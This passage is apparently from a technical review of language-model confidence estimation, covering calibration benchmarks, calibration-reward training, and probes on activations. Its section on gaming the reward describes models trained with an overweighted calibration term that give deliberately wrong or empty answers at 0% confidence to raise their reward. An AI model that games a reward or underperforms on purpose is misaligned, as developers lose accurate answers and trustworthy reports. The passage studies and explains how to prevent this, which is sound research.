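On arithmetic, the trivia-trained model ranked questions very well, but its probabilities were at the wrong level. On LAMBADA, it gave low forecasts to nearly everything. Its Brier score there was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by forecasting 50% every time.

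The forecasts on unfamiliar tasks were mostly too low. Training on four tasks instead of one improved the ranking on GSM8K, which was still unfamiliar, but the forecasts there became too high. An operator therefore can't assume that such a predictor's forecasts will be cautious on a new task.

P(IK) responded sensibly to extra information, although its training data contained only bare questions. Putting a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the rodeo question raised P(IK) from 18% to 78%. Hints for mathematics problems raised it too, and longer hints raised it more. Hints that led to a wrong answer also raised it, but by less than good hints. Hints taken from a different problem lowered it.

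A forecast of this kind may measure only how hard a question is for any model. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on two 12-billion-parameter models that had learned from different text. On the 650 trivia questions that only model A answered correctly, A's average forecast was 46% and B's was 41%. On the 826 that only B answered correctly, the averages were 41% for A and 48% for B. The forecasts therefore contain some information about the particular model, but the model that answered correctly was only five to seven percentage points more confident on average than the other. An estimate of general difficulty is still useful for deciding which questions to pass to a person, but much less useful for choosing between two models of similar ability.

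The researchers also tried asking for the forecast in words, in steps of ten percentage points, but saw no major gains in early experiments. More recently, *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) asked models to answer yes or no on whether they knew the answer. In one example, a model correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous kind of coal, but said it did not know when the prompt first asked whether it knew. In another, the model said it did not know when asked the question directly, but gave a detailed wrong answer when asked whether it knew.

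### Percentages written in words

Asking models to state their confidence became popular because commercial chatbots often don't reveal their output probabilities, and because training on human preferences distorts those probabilities. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues tested ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude on TriviaQA, SciQ and TruthfulQA in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023). Stated percentages were usually better calibrated than the models' output probabilities, often with about half the calibration error. Rescaling can also improve calibration, but it requires labelled cases to set the scale, so this advantage matters most to an operator who has none.

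The percentages are crude. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found that models mostly gave round numbers between 80% and 100%, and that the results changed with the wording of the prompt.

A model that states only a few round percentages can't rank its answers finely. Suppose a model gives 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones. It states 95% confidence in 60 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones, and 80% in the remaining ten of each. Most comparisons between a right and a wrong answer are ties, and the AUROC is 0.60. The model is also overconfident at both levels, because it is right on 75% of the first group and 50% of the second. Recalibration could correct both percentages, but an operator would still have only one useful threshold, which rejects 20 answers. If people had time to check 40, the percentages wouldn't help them choose the other 20.

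Language models have remained overconfident over several generations. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, conclude from earlier studies that current models are still often too confident in wrong answers and not confident enough in right ones. One of those studies introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and found that every model it tested stated more confidence than its accuracy justified. In the agent tests by Rabanser and colleagues, however, recent models improved in calibration but not in discrimination on GAIA. Solved examples likewise improved the calibration of P(True) in 2022 but not its discrimination.

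The percentage a model states may also differ from the probabilities it uses to pick its words. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which the prompt described a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Models correctly stated the 70% when asked, but the probabilities they assigned to "heads" and "tails" when simulating a toss did not match that figure.

### When the model may decline to answer

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a benchmark that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe in *AA-Omniscience*. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An automated system wrote them from authoritative sources, and each has one short, exact answer. One question requires the heating value of coal coke in millions of British thermal units per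 short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, while 25 counts as partly right and 28.0 as wrong.

The models have no search tools. The prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, and another model grades the replies. The benchmark has two main scores besides accuracy:

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

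The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong, partial and missing answers. The net score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, so answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above 50%. In Chow's terms, *d* is 0.5. But the prompt doesn't include the size of the penalty, so two models with the same knowledge could reasonably decline to answer at different levels of doubt.

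In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy, corrected faulty or ambiguous ones and added new ones. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking* page, the new version has 3,000 questions, and each model answers each question once. The table is based on Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The Gemini models ran at high reasoning effort and Claude at maximum effort. The last two columns and Claude's accuracy follow from the published scores. They leave out partly right answers.

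| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Share of questions answered | Errors among those answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 63% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | 83% | 21% |

The last two columns are coverage and selective risk, so each model is one point on a risk-coverage curve. Claude Opus 5.5 gives more right answers than either Gemini model, but about a fifth of its answers are wrong.

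OpenAI's models also guess often. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 50%. Its successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, had rates of 59% and 55% at the same setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The rate can change abruptly from one release to the next. On the older questions, it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra with no loss of accuracy (Artificial Analysis, September 2026).

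The rate can also depend on the questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave that model's rate as 15% on the old question set and 4% on the new one. Some of the model's errors on the old set may have been on faulty questions that the firm later removed or corrected.

### Willingness to abstain and knowledge of errors

A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a model would get 600 of 1,000 questions right if it answered them all. The table shows four ways it could use the option to decline:

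| Policy | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Accuracy when answering | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 600 | 400 | 0 | 100% | 60% | 20 |
| Decline half at random | 300 | 200 | 500 | 29% | 60% | 10 |
| Decline 250, of which 200 would be wrong | 550 | 200 | 250 | 44% | 73% | 35 |
| Decline everything | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0% | none given | 0 |

A model that declines questions at random gets a lower hallucination rate than one that declines mostly the questions it would get wrong, because every right answer it withholds enters the denominator as a declined question. The net score ranks these two policies correctly, but Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that it would have placed a model that declined everything fourth of the 36 they tested.

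Real models show the same effect. On an earlier leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. When the benchmark first appeared, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% and an accuracy of 16%, while GPT-5 at high effort had a hallucination rate of 81% and an accuracy of 39%. Leaving out partly right answers, these figures imply that about 58% of the answers Haiku gave were wrong, compared with 56% for GPT-5. Haiku's hallucination rate was lower because it gave far fewer answers, not because its answers were more reliable.

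A model's ability to recognize which of its answers are wrong is separate from its policy on when to abstain. Developers can change that policy through training or instructions, and grading that gives no credit for abstaining encourages guessing. To measure the ability, an evaluator could require an answer and a confidence score for every question, then compare models by AUROC or by their error rates at the same coverage.

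In the published results, about 96% of the answers Gemini 4 Argon gave were right. The highest accuracy of any model listed on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page was 68%. If Argon would have scored no higher than that by answering every question, it would have been right on at most 40% of the questions it declined or answered only partly. In that case, it must have had considerable information about which of its answers would be wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 may have as much, since its error rate might also be low if it answered only the half of the questions it was most confident about.

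## Training a language model to state its chance of being right

A developer can train a language model to give better estimates of its chance of being right. The simplest method is supervised training on the model's own record of right and wrong answers, which is how Kadavath and colleagues produced P(IK). *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* similarly used measured accuracy as the target for percentages written as text.

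A fixed record goes out of date if the developer keeps training the model to answer better. Reinforcement learning can train the model to answer and to state its confidence at the same time. The model attempts each question many times, a program gives each attempt a score called the reward, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. In the usual version, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and the stated confidence doesn't affect the reward. Models trained this way tend to become overconfident.

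### A reward for honest percentages

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a calibration term to this reward. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model writes its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. If *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

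*c* − (*q* − *c*)².

A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − *q*)², and a wrong one earns −*q*². If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the expected reward is

*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p* − (*q* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*).

The subtracted terms are the expected Brier score, which is lowest when *q* equals *p*, so the expected reward is highest there, at *p*². If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.36 for stating 60% but only 0.2 for stating 100%.

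The model chooses both the answer and the percentage, but it doesn't gain by giving a bad answer whose failure is easy to predict. With an honest percentage, an answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p*² on average, so a better answer always earns more. For example, an answer with a 70% chance of being right earns an average of 0.49.

Here *p* has to mean the success rate among all cases that look the same to the model, because any particular answer is already either right or wrong. The reward encourages the model to report what it can tell about its chances of being right, but doesn't provide any new evidence about them.

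*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that this kind of training learns only from confidence values the model actually produces. If the model states 95% on every attempt, training has no attempt stating 40% to reward.

### Results inside and outside the training domain

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and the researchers had removed none, one or both of the two paragraphs needed to answer it, so the answers to some questions were much less certain than others. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. For comparison, they trained a separate classifier to judge the RLVR model's answers.

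| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Six other sets: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| RLVR, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLVR, token probability of the answer | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| RLVR, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
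| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with very little loss of accuracy, but the RLVR model's token probabilities ranked answers slightly better than RLCR's stated percentages did. RLCR's Brier score was 0.21, while stating 62% for every question would have scored 0.24. RLCR's percentages were therefore right on average but gave only modest information about individual questions.

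On the other six sets, RLCR ranked answers better than any alternative, but its calibration error was still high. Averages can also hide accidental successes. The RLVR model states 85–100% confidence on everything, so it looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, where every method was right about 90% of the time.

Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis. Asking the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its HotpotQA calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's error was 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long.

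A second experiment used 15,000 mathematics problems for training. The separate classifier ranked answers better than RLCR in mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67, but RLCR scored higher on other subjects, with 0.60 compared with 0.55. Preliminary supervised training on written analyses raised RLCR's AUROC to 0.78 in mathematics and 0.66 on other subjects. It also lowered accuracy on other subjects to 43.8%, because the model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then entered an unrelated number as its final answer. Warning against this in the prompt brought accuracy back to 49.8%.

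The improvement in calibration varied with the base model. On HotpotQA, OLMo-2 7B had a calibration error of 0.09 after RLCR, compared with 0.38 after RLVR. The difference was smaller for Qwen3 8B, at 0.23 compared with 0.36. AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.58 for both models after RLCR, so their confidence scores were still poor at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The trained model's confidences could also be inconsistent with each other. If a question has only one right answer, the confidences for different answers should add up to no more than 100%. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers per question and found that the totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on other datasets.

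In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) address this by having the model list several answers at once, each with its own confidence. In one of their examples, the model gives tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. On a set of medical cases, three diagnoses listed together averaged 0.77 correct ones per case, compared with 0.65 for three separate attempts by an RLCR model. But the first diagnosis on the list was right in 43% of cases, compared with 55% for the RLCR model's answer.

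### How a model can game the reward

If the calibration term has too much weight, a model can get a higher reward by answering wrongly on purpose. Suppose a developer doubles the term, so that the reward is *c* − 2(*q* − *c*)², where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence. For any given answer, stating the true chance of being right, *p*, still gives the highest average reward, but that average is now *p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*). For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, it is −0.12. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% gets a reward of 0, which is higher than the honest average whenever the chance of being right is below 50%.

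Without any reward for correctness, giving up is the best policy on every question the model isn't certain to get right. Damani and colleagues tried training without that reward, starting from their RLVR model. The model soon gave only empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, so its accuracy was zero, and its Brier score and calibration error were perfect. Applying the calibration reward only to the text after the answer prevented this collapse, but the resulting model was less well calibrated than the one trained with RLCR.

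Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, named this behaviour *confidence reward hacking* and worked out which rewards encourage it. They consider any reward that pays *f*(*q*) for a right answer and *g*(*q*) for a wrong one. A safe reward must meet three conditions:

- *f* rises with confidence and *g* falls.
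- For any given answer, the honest percentage earns the most.
- With honest percentages, an answer that is more likely to be right earns more.

When the second condition holds, the expected reward for honesty changes with *p* at a rate of *f*(*p*) − *g*(*p*). For this reward never to fall as *p* rises, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one at every level of confidence. Because *f* rises and *g* falls, we only need to check this near 0%. RLCR's reward just meets the requirement, since right and wrong answers both earn 0 there. The reward with the doubled term fails, since a right answer at 0% earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0.

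The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, fails at any weight because its penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches 0%. A developer can fix this by excluding confidences very close to 0% or 100% and then giving the score a small enough weight.

Tan, Lin and colleagues tested these predictions by training the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The table shows its accuracy on HotpotQA questions from which they had removed two paragraphs at random:

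| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Calibration term doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Logarithmic score, full weight | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Logarithmic score, small weight | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |

The two hackable rewards reduced accuracy the most, in relative terms, on hard questions, as the theory predicts. In some cases the model answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. An operator may want that answer on a doubtful question, and doubling the term amounts to setting Chow's threshold at 50%. But a developer who doubled it to improve calibration would have set that threshold unintentionally.

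The theory doesn't predict when a model will exploit the incentive. With the doubled term, the same model gave up on nearly every problem in DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems, even though training on correctness alone reached 53% accuracy on the easy ones. On BigMath, another mathematics set, it rarely gave up, even on hard problems that it got right only about a third of the time. Meeting the three conditions also doesn't guarantee good results. Training with one reward that meets them, a hybrid with especially heavy penalties for overconfidence, reached only 33% accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems.

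### Newer ways to train confidence

Two papers from autumn 2026 report better calibration and less loss of accuracy than RLCR. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. When the answer is right, the reward is lower if the two confidences differ. When the answer is wrong, the reward is lower the more confident the model was in its reasoning.

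Together, the two added penalties reward the model for understating its confidence in the answer. If both have a weight of 0.5, for example, an answer with a 60% chance of being right gets the highest average reward at a stated confidence of about 54%. Some of the improvement in calibration may therefore come from this incentive happening to offset the usual overconfidence. This can't be the whole explanation, because the penalty for wrong answers gave slightly better calibration on unfamiliar subjects when used alone, and in that case the honest percentage gets the highest average reward.

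Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, stop using written percentages. They found that models trained to state a number mostly used a handful of values, which right and wrong answers shared. Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low. After the answer and a written analysis, it computes

confidence = *P*(high) / [*P*(high) + *P*(low)].

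This number can take any value between 0 and 1 and is a smooth function of the model's parameters. The training algorithm can therefore calculate directly how to change those parameters to reduce the error, instead of trying out different percentages and rewarding the better ones. CREDO also gives more weight in training to attempts whose outcome differs most from the model's confidence, such as confident mistakes.

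Both papers tested Qwen3 8B on mathematics, but they used different training data and test sets, so only rows from the same paper are comparable. In the last column, Lee and Lee's models were trained on mathematics and tested on other subjects, while Fan and colleagues' models were trained on programming and tested on mathematics. DCPO, an earlier method, rewards the answer for correctness and, separately, the stated confidence for calibration.

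| Paper | Method | Accuracy in mathematics | AUROC | ECE | ECE outside the training domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Lee | RLVR | 66.6% | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| | RLCR | 66.0% | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| | RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Fan and colleagues | RLVR | 70.6% | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| | RLCR | 68.2% | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| | DCPO | 72.2% | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| | CREDO | 75.3% | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

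CREDO's three mathematics figures come from a single training run, while the paper's other figures are averages over three runs. Its AUROC lead is large enough that this probably matters little. With the smaller Qwen2.5 7B, RL-ARC also improved calibration, but its AUROC on unfamiliar subjects was 0.54, the same as RLCR's and barely above chance.

Some of the improvement from these methods is possible without calibration training. Fan and colleagues replaced the RLVR model's written percentage with the average of all the percentages it might have written, weighted by their probabilities. With no further training, this raised the model's AUROC in mathematics from 0.78 to 0.86, higher than that of RLCR with written percentages, but hardly changed its calibration error. A developer who only needs to rank answers by their chance of being right, and has access to the output probabilities, may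 therefore get much of the benefit this way.

A continuous score also gives an operator finer control over when the model abstains. In mathematics, CREDO offered 372 usable thresholds, compared with 15 for RLCR. In programming, half of DCPO's answers had the same confidence score, the highest it gave.

CREDO's training target combines whether the particular attempt succeeded with the average success rate of eight attempts at the same question. Including the average reduces noise, but it pulls the score towards the difficulty of the question and away from the quality of the attempt. Suppose the two are weighted equally and the model gets a question right half the time. An attempt that is recognizably 90% likely to be right then has an ideal score of only 72.5%.

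### What a model learns from its own record

A well-calibrated model may have learned how often it succeeds on familiar kinds of question, or how to detect doubt in its own answers. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, tried to distinguish the two. They trained ten small open-weight models, including Qwen, Llama and Mistral models, to predict their own accuracy on factual multiple-choice questions before answering. The questions covered science and other academic subjects, medicine, and arithmetic, and the models could not write out their reasoning.

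When a model answers without writing out its reasoning, researchers can read its probability for each option directly. Yax and colleagues defined accuracy on a question as the probability the model gives to the right option. They defined *output consistency* as one minus the entropy of the options' probabilities, scaled so that 0 means an even spread and 1 means one option has all the probability. Suppose a model gives one of four options 95% and divides the rest evenly among the other three. Its consistency is 0.82 whichever option it favours, but its accuracy is 95% if that option is right and under 2% if it is wrong.

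The researchers added a small set of trainable parameters and a probe to a copy of each model, and trained them to predict the original model's accuracy. They held out whole topics for testing. The correlation with accuracy was 0.04 for the models' stated percentages before training and 0.73 for the probe's predictions after training. Part of this difference may come from using a probe instead of written percentages.

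In medicine and the academic subjects, the predictions correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy. For Qwen3.5 9B on medical questions, the correlation was 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. When the model strongly favoured a wrong option, the predicted accuracy was often high. The predicted accuracy never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, although the model's real accuracy on many questions was close to zero.

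Arithmetic gave the opposite result, with the same model's predictions correlating more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). Yax and colleagues suspected this was because the test questions resembled the training questions. The test questions were multiplications by a one-digit number, and the training questions had included harder multiplications and the addition and subtraction of one-digit numbers.

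Every trained model was tested on all the subjects. The predictions of models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on medical and academic questions. The predictions of models trained on medical or academic questions tracked consistency on every subject. The pattern also held for individual questions. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was in meaning from the nearest training questions, the closer the prediction was to consistency rather than accuracy. The correlation was 0.49, so distance explains only part of the difference.

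The models also learned to follow consistency before they learned their accuracy on particular kinds of question. When the researchers attached the probe to the middle of the network instead of the end, its predictions still followed consistency but mostly stopped following accuracy. The probe is therefore unlikely to have been merely copying the answer probabilities, which the network computes at its end.

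Yax and colleagues compare the two signals to first-person and third-person knowledge. The first signal is how settled the model's own answer is, which is available to the model on any subject. The second is how often the model is right on a particular kind of question, such as one-digit multiplication. This is more like what an outside observer could learn from the model's past results, and accuracy on multiplication is of little use for questions about eye disease.

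On unfamiliar subjects, this kind of training therefore offers little protection against confident errors. A model answers consistently when it holds a belief firmly, whether the belief is true or false, so the trained predictor gives both kinds of answer a high chance of success. Semantic entropy has the same weakness with self-consistent errors, although it needs ten runs of the model and the trained predictor needs only one. The weakness on unfamiliar subjects also fits the results of Tan, Sun and colleagues, whose probes detected many self-consistent errors when trained and tested on the same question set.

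These findings may not fully apply to methods such as RLCR. A model that has written out its reasoning can use evidence that models predicting their accuracy before answering didn't have, such as a missing paragraph or a doubtful step. The experiment also covered only small models and multiple-choice questions. Still, a developer who trains a model to state its confidence on trivia questions and then deploys it in a hospital should expect it to detect uncertain answers better than confident mistakes. To detect confident mistakes, the developer needs graded answers to medical questions or a source of evidence outside the model.

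## Reading coming errors from a model's internal states

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it answers a question. These may contain evidence of a coming error that doesn't appear in the answer or the output probabilities. Researchers look for this evidence with probes, the small classifiers that detected many self-consistent errors in the experiments by Tan, Sun and colleagues. A probe takes very little computation to run, but it needs access to the model's internals.

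### Building a probe

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. After each layer, every token has its own activation vector, a list of several thousand numbers that the later layers build on. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, used one such vector per task to predict whether a program would work before the model had written any of it. The model was a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. The tasks were 444 problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that checks programs with unit tests. The procedure had five steps:

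1. Run the model on the task description and record the vector at the last token, which has 2,560 numbers.
2. Let the model write its program, and label the vector "pass" or "fail" according to the tests.
3. Set aside a fifth of the tasks.
4. Compress the remaining vectors to fewer numbers and fit a logistic regression that predicts the label.
5. Apply the regression to the tasks set aside and compute the AUROC.

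Di Cicco repeated this with 50 random splits and averaged the results. Testing on separate tasks is essential because, with 2,560 numbers for each of about 355 training tasks, a regression could separate passes from failures even if the labels were random. Di Cicco recorded eight layers and chose one for each split using only the training tasks, since picking the layer with the best test score would have made the probe look better than it is.

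A simpler probe uses the difference between two averages. Suppose the vectors had only two numbers and averaged (4, 3) before right answers and (1, −1) before wrong ones. The direction from wrong to right is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the midpoint is (2.5, 1). A new question with the vector (3.5, 2) differs from the midpoint by (1, 1), so its score is (1 × 3 + 1 × 4)/5 = 1.4. The score is positive, which puts the question on the side of the right answers. Such scores can be used to rank questions, but they aren't probabilities.

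### Predictions before the first word

A probe applied at the end of the prompt uses only the model's processing of the question, so it gives the same score to every answer the model might sample. If the model answers a question correctly half the time, the probe can't predict which attempts will succeed.

Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used the difference of averages on six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They fitted the probes on trivia questions from TriviaQA and tested them on other trivia questions and five further sets. For comparison, they trained an outside classifier on the same records. It saw only a numerical summary of each question, computed by a separate OpenAI model. They also asked each model to state its confidence. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the six models:

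| Questions | Probe | Outside classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

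On trivia, the outside classifier beat the probe for five of the six models, so activations weren't necessary for predicting errors on familiar questions. The probe beat the classifier on the new sets, by a wide margin for cities and sums, though the largest model's stated confidence predicted errors on sums even better (0.91 compared with 0.84). On GSM8K, the probe was close to chance. Probes fitted on GSM8K did better, so the activations contained some information about errors in mathematics, but along a different direction than for trivia.

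The probes needed few labelled cases. About 160 gave robust results, and 2,560 did as well as the full set of more than 48,000.

The scores seem to reflect how familiar a subject is to the model. For one model, the right answers with the highest scores included the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. Its answer for A. A. Milne also scored high, but was ten years too late. Questions that a model answered with "I don't know" had the lowest scores, which suggests that the probe measures something like confidence. These replies counted as wrong answers, which probably raised the AUROC somewhat, even though an operator can spot them without a probe.

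Mathematics is more predictable when researchers fit the probe to mathematics. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes on mathematics and programming problems, again before the model had written anything. One of their models was GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model with three levels of reasoning effort. They sampled five solutions per problem and counted the most common answer. As a baseline, they used a classifier that sees only which words the problem contains, with more weight on rarer words. The AUROCs are averages over three sets of mathematics problems:

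| Reasoning effort | Problems solved | Probe | Word counts | Problem length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

As the model reasoned for longer, it solved more problems, but its remaining failures became harder to predict. One likely reason is that more of the outcome depends on what happens after the probe records the activations. A small neural network probe reached 0.76 at high effort, so some of the information may still be present in a more complicated form. But the same kind of network scored only 0.67 at medium effort, and one of the three sets, AIME 2025, has just 30 problems, so some of this variation may be noise.

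Lugoloobi and colleagues also tested whether the activations reflect difficulty for students or for the model. They used about 4,000 problems from a mathematics competition, each with a difficulty rating based on students' results. Probes predicted the students' difficulty with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The probes predicted the model's own success rate less well, at 0.40 to 0.64, with the lowest figure again at high effort. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the probes for the model's success rate, because the researchers estimated GPT-OSS's rate from only five attempts per problem. Each estimate could take only six values, and most must have been near the top of the range.

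Even so, the probe for the model's own success predicted its failures better than the students' ratings did at every level of effort. Difficulty for the model and difficulty for people also diverged as effort increased. An operator who routes problems by how hard people find them would therefore make avoidable mistakes.

The study mainly proposes using probes for *routing*, sending each question to the cheapest model that is likely to answer it correctly. Suppose a small model costs 1 cent per question and a large one 10 cents. If probes identify 70% of questions as safe for the small model, the average cost falls from 10 cents to 3.7. On MATH, a set of competition problems, routing with probes matched the accuracy of the best single model at up to 70% lower cost. In some other settings the savings were smaller, down to 17%. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that the quality of the success estimates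 limited the results more than the routing rule did.

For code, simple word counts predict failure almost as well as probes on a model's activations. On LiveCodeBench, where a model counted as succeeding if any of five programs passed, the probes had AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.91 and the word counts 0.64 to 0.86. Some kinds of programming problem are much harder than others, and word counts can pick them out by their vocabulary.

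This matters for Di Cicco's result, an AUROC of 0.881. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, so he checked whether the probe was just measuring length. For each of the 2,560 numbers the probe reads, he fitted a line that predicted it from prompt length, subtracted the prediction and trained the probe on what was left. The AUROC fell only to 0.842. More flexible models that used prompt length alone did no better than 0.657, so length explains little of the signal. But Di Cicco did not compare the probe with word counts. The results from Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that word counts could have come much closer to the probe's AUROC. He also limited each program to 1,024 tokens, so some programs may have failed because they were cut off, and the probe may partly predict which tasks need long solutions.

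A warning at this stage would have been useful to that model's operator, whatever the signal consists of. The model failed 266 of the 444 tasks on the first attempt. Given the error messages and up to four more attempts, it repaired only 20 of those failures.

### Once the answer has begun

After the model has answered, a probe can use the activations at the answer itself. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that the choice of token matters a great deal. In the sentence "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the best place for a probe is "Hartford", since changing that word would change whether the answer is right. Earlier researchers had usually taken the last token of the whole response. The table shows AUROCs for two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on trivia, mathematics and Winobias, a test of gender stereotypes:

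| Error detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| P(True), asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.45–0.73 |
| Lowest raw score among the answer's tokens | 0.53–0.89 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.72–0.82 |
| Probe at the end of the response | 0.71–0.86 |
| Probe at the end of the exact answer | 0.83–0.95 |

The signal was strong right after the question, weakened while the model wrote the words leading up to the answer, and peaked at the answer. This suggests two sources of information, one about whether the model can handle the question and another about the answer it gave.

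Comparing answers to the same question provides evidence for the second source, because the probe can't rely on differences in question difficulty. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and selected the one with the highest probe score. Accuracy rose on all three tests. The gain was minimal on trivia questions that a model usually got right, but it was 30 to 40 percentage points on some kinds of question where the model mostly gave a wrong answer or was split between a right and a wrong one. A majority vote can't produce these gains, because it selects the wrong answer whenever that answer is more common. The model's activations therefore contained information about its errors that it had not used to generate its answers.

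A useful signal can also appear while the model is still reasoning. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests probes on a model that passes its activations through the same layers several times. Forty-eight tokens into the reasoning, before any answer appeared, a probe predicted the eventual outcome with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for surface features of the text. The test included only 45 wrong answers, so the difference of 0.243 is uncertain (confidence interval 0.129 to 0.365). A language model trained to judge the visible text did about as well as the activations at predicting which questions the looped model would get right. But the activations still gave some information when the researcher compared two answers to the same question.

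Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, looked for right answers that a model has available internally but doesn't choose. For Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, they trained a probe to pick the right option from the model's activations and compared its accuracy with the model's own. On TruthfulQA, the probe was right about 20 percentage points more often than the model. On a test of stereotypes about age, its lead was 9 points for Qwen and 29 for Llama. On tests of factual knowledge, such as the science questions of ARC-Challenge, its lead was mostly close to zero and never more than 3.4 points.

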